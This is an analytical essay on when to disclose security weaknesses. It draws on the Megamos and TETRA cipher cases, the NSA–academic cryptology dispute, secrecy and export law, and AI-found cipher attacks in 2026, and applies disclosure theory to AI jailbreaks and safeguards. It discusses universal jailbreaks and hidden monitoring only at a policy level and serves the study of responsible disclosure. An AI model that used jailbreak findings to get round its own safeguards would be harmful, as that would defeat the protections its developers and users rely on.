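The car cipher passed through a longer chain of companies. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), Thales designed it, the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic put it on a chip, and Delphi built the immobilizers for Volkswagen and other carmakers. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, list models with the cipher from more than two dozen brands. They began their work after hearing from police that thieves were stealing some cars in ways nobody could explain. They reconstructed the cipher by studying Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian company's commercial software for car keys, so the secret had already spread beyond the firms that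 were supposed to keep it.

The researchers told EM in November 2012. Good practice at the time was to give hardware makers about six months to respond, but EM reacted slowly. Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only in late May 2013, less than three months before the conference, and went to the High Court in London.

Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary ban in June. Taking apart a purchased product is not normally a breach of confidence in English law. But York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the companies had raised enough doubt about how Tango's makers obtained the algorithm, and the judge thought Thales or Volkswagen would probably win at a full trial. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars." The researchers had refused the companies' request to cut part of the paper.

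In Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, the computer scientist Ed Felten attacked the decision and suspected that Volkswagen mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. A reader replied with a passage from the judgment in which the judge, Birss, wrote that he would have refused the ban if he had believed this. Birss was willing to let the public know that there was a weakness but not how to exploit it. He noted that a shortened paper could still reveal that the researchers had worked out the cipher and that an attack on it existed. Felten's better point was that shortening the paper would remove the part most useful to other engineers, the diagnosis of what had gone wrong and why.

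The two sides later settled, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Verdult and colleagues understood that the industry had by then taken measures against the two of their three attacks that relied on badly chosen keys and settings. The third exploited the cipher itself, and only a redesign could stop it. They estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more per key, for cars that could sell for over $50,000. It is hard to say whether the two-year delay prevented any thefts. Thieves who already had a suitable tool did not need the paper, but others might have built one from it.

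#### TETRA

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the TETRA radio standard but kept its ciphers secret. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict nondisclosure agreement could see them, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Philips Crypto developed one of the ciphers, TEA1, for ETSI's expert group on algorithms. Other members of the group evaluated it, but no outside cryptologists did.

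TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits. An attacker therefore has to try at most 2^32 keys, or about 4.3 billion, instead of 2^80. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. One of the developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction was a condition of export approval, and that it was in the specification and plainly visible in the code. Experts in the group could see the weakness for a quarter of a century, while the data sheets given to customers listed an 80-bit key.

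Three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue found this flaw and four others in 2020. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* reports that they informed the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that December and delayed publication until July 2023, partly to give emergency services time to prepare. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) then gave the first thorough public analysis of the standard's security. The researchers put the reconstructed ciphers online in August.

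In October ETSI's technical committee decided to release all the radio ciphers, including three new ones. Its spokesperson told Land Mobile, in *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms*, that secrecy had been "common practice in the early 1990s" but that governments now widely rely on public ciphers. By then, keeping the older ciphers secret would have protected little. Outside academics soon began analyzing the ciphers, and *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* examines TEA3, the version for police and emergency services outside Europe. Publication did not fix TEA1, however, and its users had to switch to another cipher or encrypt their messages a second time before transmission. Midnight Blue reported in 2025 that one product for this second layer of encryption also shortened its key, from 128 bits to 56.

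### Vetting members and repairing quietly

Defenders of closed groups say they can vet members and prepare a repair before criminals hear of the problem. The second claim has some support. Dutch officials and radio users had more than two and a half years to prepare for the TETRA disclosure, and the details stayed out of public view until the agreed date. A similar delay gave carmakers time to correct some of the poor settings in Megamos keys. In both cases, however, the warning came from outsiders. The closed group kept the details private afterwards, but it had not found the weakness itself or, in the case of TEA1, had not acted on what it could see.

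Vetting helped much less. It controls who receives the official documents, and the people who broke these ciphers didn't need them because they could work from cards, radios or software that was on sale. Verdult and colleagues counted four widely used immobilizer chips with secret ciphers. Researchers had already broken three, and Megamos was the fourth. This is better evidence than a list of famous failures because it covers the main products in one market, not just those that made the news. Verdult and colleagues also observed that once someone uncovers a secret cipher of this kind, the first published attack often follows within weeks. The Willes family's methods were easier to keep secret because foreign diplomats could not buy a copy and take it apart.

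A firm may also want a flaw kept secret because disclosure could reduce sales, lead to compensation claims or force it to pay for replacements. These motives can coexist with a fear of crime, and an outsider who sees only the request for silence can't tell how much each one matters. In the NXP and Volkswagen cases, the request at least went before a judge who could hear the other side, but most researchers never get to court. In interviews described by Lawfare, security researchers said they had abandoned projects or withheld findings because of legal risk. The interviews can't show how common this is, but people less worried about the law can still exploit a flaw that a researcher drops for fear of a lawsuit.

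The best reason for a closed group to ask for more time is that repairs are slow. The owner of a ten-year-old car can hardly replace its immobilizer cipher, while a thief can use a published method at once. Still, an owner who knows of the weakness can fit a mechanical steering lock, and a police force can keep sensitive conversations off a weak radio channel. Makers can also keep selling faulty products while the weakness stays secret. Carmakers were still using the mid-1990s Megamos cipher in 2012, and every car sold with it added to the eventual cost of repair. A delay is easier to justify if the maker stops selling the weak design in the meantime.

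A developer can change the safeguards on a hosted AI model far faster than a carmaker can replace keys, so developers can't use slow repairs to justify a long silence under the NDAs in some AI bug bounties. Open-weight models are more like cars because they are harder to fix after release.

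## Historical cases: academic cryptology and the attempts to restrict it

The researchers who reverse-engineered travel cards and car keys belonged to an academic field that hardly existed before 1976. Until then, the NSA held most American knowledge of cryptology. Over the next six years, cryptology became an open science, although officials tried to slow the change through patent law, export law, research grants and requests for restraint. Those tools still exist in some form, and a government that wanted to keep AI model weaknesses secret would probably try them first.

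### The dispute of 1976 to 1982

The dispute began when Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. The NSA accepted that they had worked without access to classified material. It regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, wrote to warn that the institute's articles and conferences on cryptology might break the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters from the journal Science found that he worked for the NSA. Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with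 National Security Implications* that Inman could cite a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Hellman and two graduate students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October, so he asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court found Hellman guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, since Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. A vague law and one unofficial letter were thus enough to keep the students from presenting their own results. They stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

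The government did act against inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to reveal the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

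Inman had become director on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He traveled to California to find out why academics cared about ciphers, since the only private buyers of ciphers he knew of were drug dealers. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. An internal panel then gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary measures. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance in Congress. In a 1979 speech he appealed for restraint and warned that unlimited public discussion of cryptology could seriously damage intelligence gathering and the protection of the government's own secrets.

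The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In April 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already checked and found no such directive. In 1980 Inman objected to grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and proposed that they ask the NSA for support instead. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results. The NSF funded him, but required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to those terms and negotiated different ones.

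The House Committee on Government Operations (1980), in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, largely took the researchers' side. It found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims to control public research in cryptology, and thought that restrictions would raise enormous constitutional questions. It also criticized the agency for telling authors that it would rather they didn't publish but couldn't say why. Hellman had also asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they refused to tell him. Any agency that asks for restraint has this problem, because a list of topics to avoid would show outsiders where to look.

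By then a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel, was looking for a compromise. They considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead:

1. An author sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
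2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

Davida, who was a member, dissented alone. He thought that a voluntary system could be a first step toward a compulsory one.

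By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors. The agency was still dissatisfied because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal before its reviewers understood it. Inman recalled that the review system fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Neither account mentions an important paper that the system stopped.

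The trial had unusually good conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewers were also experts. Far more people study AI models, so reviewing every paper would be much harder, though an agency might be able to review a small class of findings, such as universal jailbreaks.

The National Academy of Sciences studied the wider problem and concluded in 1982 that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken the country. It allowed for a small gray area between open and classified research, where limited restrictions could be justified if four conditions all held. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use and have military applications. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The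 United States had to be the only source, or any other sources had to guard the information equally well. A universal jailbreak of an American model might meet the first three conditions, with another adversary in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is harder to meet, because people abroad can use many of the same models and search for the same jailbreak.

### The NSA's case and Inman's later view

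According to Wallerstein, the NSA had three worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not break. They might learn that the ciphers they already used were weak. And civilians might publish principles similar to those behind American codes, which would help an enemy attack those codes.

The third worry was serious because the government replaced its equipment so slowly. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes that had to last until 2030. It often extended a machine's life with small modifications, but these changes would be useless if outsiders published a better attack on the basic design. Delaying publication by a few years could therefore help a lot. The agency was also right that foreign governments would read the papers.

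But people were slow to adopt the academics' ciphers, which limited the damage to intelligence, as Inman later acknowledged. Hellman added that even people with strong ciphers often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages. By 2014 Inman was worried instead that weak security outside government could harm the country, and he cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's.

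Inman's change of mind is good evidence because it goes against the interests of the agency he once led, but it is a judgment about only one forecast. The slow adoption of encryption also delayed the benefits of openness. A dangerous AI finding might spread much faster, since using a jailbreak requires no new equipment. Hellman, on the other side of the dispute, admitted that he had gone ahead partly out of ego and had looked for reasons afterwards. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but he realized that the discovery could have been something as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

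### Laws that could apply to research on AI models

| Legal tool | What it covers | Main limit | Private research on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Leaves out independent work | Only if the work draws on classified material or the government has control of it |
| Patent secrecy | Inventions in patent applications | Inventors can avoid it by not applying | Possibly a new safeguard, but hardly ever a jailbreak |
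| Export control of technical data | Know-how about controlled goods and technology | Exempts most published information and fundamental research | Unpublished details, if the rules cover the technology |
| Restricted Data | Information on nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produces it | Applies only to nuclear subjects | Possibly a model's weapon instructions, but probably not the jailbreak that produced them |

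President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying private research that revealed no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order limited classification to information the government owned or controlled. An official therefore can't classify an independent researcher's jailbreak simply because it is dangerous.

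#### Patent secrecy

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security." The Patent Office may raise questions but cannot refuse. According to the House committee, the armed services' patent board had requested over 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten.

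After the Davida affair, the NSA began requiring a board of its most senior staff to approve each request for a secrecy order. The agency had seven orders in force in 1980, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. Someone who finds a weakness in an AI model can avoid the patent secrecy law, because publishing a finding doesn't require a patent. A company that applies to patent a new safeguard would be more exposed to a secrecy order.

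#### Export control and fundamental research

Export law controls technical data as well as goods, and officials may count sharing such data with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used these rules to bar foreign scientists from a conference on computer technology in California. It gave way after the State Department intervened, but placed conditions on what speakers could tell the foreign scientists.

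The Justice Department had already concluded in 1978 that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought review before publication might be lawful if the guidelines were precise and authors had proper procedural protection. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government did not publish it for almost two years. Also in 1978, an appeals court upheld the rules for technical data on missile parts, but only by reading them narrowly, as covering information closely related to specific military items.

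The exemption for fundamental research grew out of this dispute. In 1985 President Reagan directed that federally funded research of the kind scientists normally publish should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification to control any exceptions. The Commerce Department's export rules contain a similar exemption for research that researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. A researcher who signs an NDA to join an AI bug bounty may therefore lose the exemption, while a colleague who plans to publish the same finding keeps it. This difference has legal consequences only if the export rules cover the technology.

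A government can also restrict the model itself, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Such a restriction is easier to defend in court than a ban on a paper about the model, because free-speech law protects publications much more strongly than it protects a commercial service.

#### Free speech and the Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Officials told him he needed an arms export license, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She also found that the licensing system was a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication) and lacked the safeguards that the Constitution requires.

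An appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. But the court withdrew that decision when it decided to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Also in 2000, another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

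The government had argued that code differs from ordinary speech because a computer can run it. It could argue the same about a jailbreak, which is text that makes a machine do something. But jailbreaks are often in plain language, and researchers use examples to explain how a safeguard fails, so a court would probably treat them as speech too. Some restrictions could still be lawful. The Bernstein judges objected to officials' broad discretion and the lack of procedural safeguards, so a narrow rule with quick access to a court would have a better chance of being upheld.

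#### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, so such information is often called "born classified." In March 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine paid about $250,000 in legal costs.

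Inman's failed bill would have given cryptology similar treatment. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptology were already born classified. Nothing in atomic law makes jailbreaks secret either. But if a jailbroken model produced a workable nuclear weapon design, that design might be Restricted Data even though the model belonged to a private company.

Physicists had also tried voluntary secrecy before the government stepped in. In April 1940 American scientists agreed to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that could help Germany. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that leading physicists no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to do the same. If AI researchers who normally publish their jailbreaks all stopped publishing about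 one model, rivals could similarly infer that they were withholding something important.

None of these tools gives a government general power over private research on AI models. A government can get further by making secrecy a condition of something researchers want, as the NSF did with Adleman's grant. Companies and agencies can do the same when they offer money or early access to a model. A researcher who has agreed to secrecy will find it harder to claim free speech protection later.

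### Public competitions for ciphers

The government eventually adopted the academics' methods for its own standards. DES keys were so short that in 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days. NIST had already asked cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs and explain them, while IBM and the NSA had declined to explain the S-boxes in DES.

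Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, and cryptographers, including the rival designers, began attacking them. Other participants found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference at which its designers presented it. NIST picked five finalists in 1999 and the following year chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the US government approved it for top secret information when used with longer keys. The NSA, which had once worried about foreigners reading American papers, now relied on a cipher that two Belgians had designed in public.

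NIST began a second competition in 2016 for ciphers that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods. One entry, SIKE, attracted interest because its keys were very short. It had survived several rounds of review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* in July 2022. SIKE's users had to send extra information with their public keys, and the two researchers used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret key from that information. The attack broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, without a quantum computer.

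SIKE is a success for open competition because researchers broke it before it became a standard, although a few companies had already tried it in experiments. It is also a warning about how long open review can take, since cryptographers had known the underlying design since 2011 and the theorem used to break it was even older.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK had been through two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours, a figure eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on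 HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* also reports, and used roughly $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com, and no deployed system depended on it.

The model also sped up a known line of attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Outsiders can check the HAWK result more easily. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers keys from a weaker version. A small improvement to an attack that is still impractical, like the one on AES, can't be tested that way. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts may need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

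Willison (2026) quotes a more hopeful remark that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world is still choosing new ones. That is right for candidates such as HAWK, but less reassuring for ciphers already in use, because the case also suggests that several years without a published attack are now weaker evidence of security than they used to be.

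AI developers could copy some of this by letting outsiders attack a new safeguard before relying on it, and publishing the failures once the design has been dropped or repaired. But cipher competitions work partly because the organizers can discard a broken entry and choose a stronger one. With AI safeguards, every candidate may turn out to be breakable, and the model is often already in use when outsiders first get to test it.

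### The joint statement of December 5, 2026

Anthropic treated two sets of cryptographic findings very differently within a week. On November 30 it published papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* that the papers described a theoretical quantum attack and that experts saw no immediate risk. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that an attacker would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Other cryptographers could therefore study the full method at little risk.

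The second set concerned cryptography already in wide use, and the public first heard of it from the government. On December 2 the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant ciphers. It mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but did not name them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not give all the details, but that people should assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advisory's wording that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, and that RSA might be safe for a while. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers.

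*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes wilder speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on December 5, partly to calm people. They made clear that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, and promised to move their own systems to the new ciphers by the first half of 2027.

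The companies disclosed only part of what they knew at the first of the four levels of knowledge, existence and severity. They confirmed that weaknesses exist and indicated roughly how dangerous they are, but did not say which algorithms are affected or whether the attacks break or only weaken them. At the second level, general cause, they revealed that the flaws are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's software, and that the new standards rest on different mathematics. They withheld the third level, the working method, and released none of the fourth, its harmful output, which for a cipher would be recovered keys, forged signatures or deciphered messages.

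This was enough for defenders to start work, because NIST's public competition had already produced quantum-resistant standards, and users could switch to them without knowing what was wrong with the old ciphers. But an organization that uses both RSA and elliptic curves still can't tell which to replace first, except by relying on inferences like Valsorda's, which a skilled attacker can also read. Naming the affected algorithms would have shown attackers where to concentrate, but informed outsiders had already narrowed the list by December 3, so withholding the names probably protected less than withholding the method.

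Outsiders also have to take the severity of the discovery largely on trust. British officials confirmed that it was real and posed no immediate threat, which helps, but they are insiders too. If the companies have a practical attack, they could prove it without revealing the method by recovering a test key chosen by an independent cryptographer. A theoretical weakness would be harder to demonstrate, and a public demonstration might cause more alarm than it relieved.

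Goldwasser supports withholding details while defenders prepare, but not slowing the research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies cited her argument, and they have an interest in avoiding limits on their work. Still, two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months, so it is risky to assume that nobody else will.

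Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. This could stop criminals, but it could also deny academic cryptologists the best tools for the kind of public testing that exposed flaws in SIKE and HAWK. The companies have not set a date for releasing their methods. For now, only a closed group that includes governments and some technology firms has the findings. This arrangement will become coordinated disclosure only if the group's members agree on when to publish.

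## Theory: when publishing a weakness helps defenders

IBM and the NSA made users of DES safer by keeping an attack secret, while researchers broke SIKE under public review before it could become a standard. Theorists have tried to explain when secrecy helps defenders and when publication does. Most of them wrote about ordinary software, so applying their conclusions to AI models requires checking which of their premises still hold.

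### Anderson's equivalence argument

Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, say that openness makes it safer because more people can spot flaws. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out:

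1. A large system has many flaws, which are independent of one another. Testers come across them at random, and the maker repairs each one immediately.
2. Testing uncovers the easiest flaws first. After t hours of testing and repair, the system still fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start.
3. Closing the system makes every flaw λ times harder to find, for the maker's testers as well as for attackers.
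4. Attackers now make progress at only 1/λ of the speed. But the maker's t hours of testing were worth only t/λ hours of open testing, so more flaws remain. The failure rate is K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again.

If λ is 5, for example, a flaw that used to take 10 minutes to find takes 50 minutes, whoever is looking. In the long run it makes no difference whether the system is open or closed.

Anderson did not think that real systems work like this. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. But when governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Such a theorem is useful because it helps people find which of the ideal conditions real cases don't meet.

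Anderson's theorem is about access to a system, not about publishing a known flaw, but some of its conditions matter for both. Repairs are rarely immediate. When he wrote, most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches that many users had not installed. Flaws are also not always independent. Banks had used certain cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, with little attention from outsiders. After the first attacks appeared in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. A published jailbreak could similarly lead to many more attacks if it reveals a technique that works in many variations.

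The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that when flaws are numerous and unrelated, publishing and fixing one hardly protects the people who install the patch and makes everyone else an easy target. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, and has only one chance in a thousand of removing the one the attacker will use.

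Whether this applies to AI depends on how closely jailbreaks are related. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, which resembles Rescorla's endless supply. But the researchers made them by combining simple public techniques, so many of them are probably related, and one good fix might stop a whole group.

Anderson also gives reasons to let outsiders test a system. Hostile testers often find far more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and a second tester may quickly find new ones in software that seemed reliable after one person had tested it at length. A developer could accept these arguments for outside access and still ask testers to report privately.

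### Swire on what each side learns

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The law professor Peter Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's privacy counselor, wrote in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a mailing list on software flaws, that both clichés are often wrong. The paper he was announcing, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), sorts cases by how much a disclosure helps each side:

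| | Defenders learn little | Defenders learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn little | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: disclosure improves security |
| Attackers learn a lot | Military: secrecy improves security | Information sharing: disclosure has large benefits and large costs |

The working method of a new jailbreak usually belongs in the bottom right, because the developer needs it to fix the weakness and an attacker can use it unchanged. News that a serious weakness exists often belongs in the top right.

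Swire thinks that secrecy works best against a first attack. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), he imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. A trespasser may fall into it once, but a survivor will walk around it next time and can tell friends where it is. Computer attackers can usually repeat their attempts easily, so they discover hidden defenses. The same is true of a hosted AI model, where anyone with an account can send prompts and see which get through. A developer can make this harder by suspending suspicious accounts.

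Secrecy can sometimes stay useful even after repeated attacks. The owner of the house can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that each attack is like the first. An intruder may also walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. A developer therefore has a better case for secrecy about monitoring that users can't see than about a filter that visibly refuses their requests.

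Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many third-party users, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing hostile ones, and when no authority can make them all adopt a defense. Software on millions of private computers meets all three conditions, but a hosted AI model does not, because one company can install the repair and whoever finds the weakness can report it to that company privately. Other developers whose models share the weakness still need to hear about it, as do businesses that have built products on the model.

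How much attackers learn also depends on what they already know. Swire compared the belief that attackers know everything to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which share prices reflect even private information. Shostack + Friends Blog disputed his account and described three markets for information about flaws: a public one, a restricted one among official sharing groups, and an underground one. A flaw that is absent from the public market may still be for sale in the underground one.

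### Shevlane and Dafoe on the limits of the software analogy

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a phrase from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security to argue for openness, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

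Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments for publishing hold for software because of facts that may not be true in other fields. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

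The two researchers ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. They expect publication to help attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. A new insight is most useful to experts, while ready-made code helps beginners. The researchers also ask whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

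Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They still take into account that attackers may rediscover a weakness themselves, because no rule among researchers can prevent that.

One of their examples resembles the lock dispute of 1851. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing weaknesses was normal in computer security.

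Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only the effects on security, leaving out scientific progress and other benefits. They also had in mind AI that exploits ordinary social habits, rather than weaknesses in AI models. For example, they describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people trust familiar voices, a habit that a software patch can't change.

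A jailbreak is closer to a software flaw than to the fake telephone call, because it is a weakness in a product that a company may be able to repair. But a company can change a model quickly without repairing it. The lesson from software applies if a small change removes the weakness, but much of the benefit of publication disappears if the weakness comes from how such models work and returns in a new form after every fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies most clearly to harmful output. They point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a model's weapon instructions are of little use to a developer trying to repair its safeguards.

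Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, have more confidence in the lessons of computer security. They argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, and that published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. But they favor coordinated disclosure over telling everyone at once. They also mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than cybersecurity because its flaws are hard to fix.

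So the two papers differ less about method than about how often publication will help defenders. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a way to test models' resistance to jailbreaks, takes a similar middle position. It proposes publishing overall results, broad types of attack and sanitized examples, and deciding whether to publish the rest based on how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, and whether anyone can patch it.

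### A simple model of exposure

A small calculation can illustrate how rediscovery and repair interact, but it does not estimate the risk from any real weakness.

Suppose that someone finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Hostile parties find the same flaw independently at a constant rate of r times a year, and the flaw stays unrepaired for T years. The chance that they have found it by time s is 1 − e^(−rs). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives the expected time for which the flaw is both unrepaired and in hostile hands:

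T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Publishing a flaw reveals it to attackers at once, but it may also shorten the time until the flaw is repaired to P years. If every year that attackers know about the flaw does the same harm, publishing is better when P is smaller than the result of the formula.

| Rate of hostile discovery (r) | Time to repair in secret (T) | Expected time in hostile hands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.057 a year | 5 years | 0.65 years, or about 8 months |
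| 0.057 a year | 3 months | About 16 hours |
| 12 a year | 6 months | 0.42 years, or about 5 months |
| 12 a year | 3 months | About 2 months |
| 12 a year | 1 week | About 18 hours |

The lower rate is an estimate for one stockpile of secret software flaws. The higher rate, an average of once a month, is an assumption for a flaw that many people are looking for.

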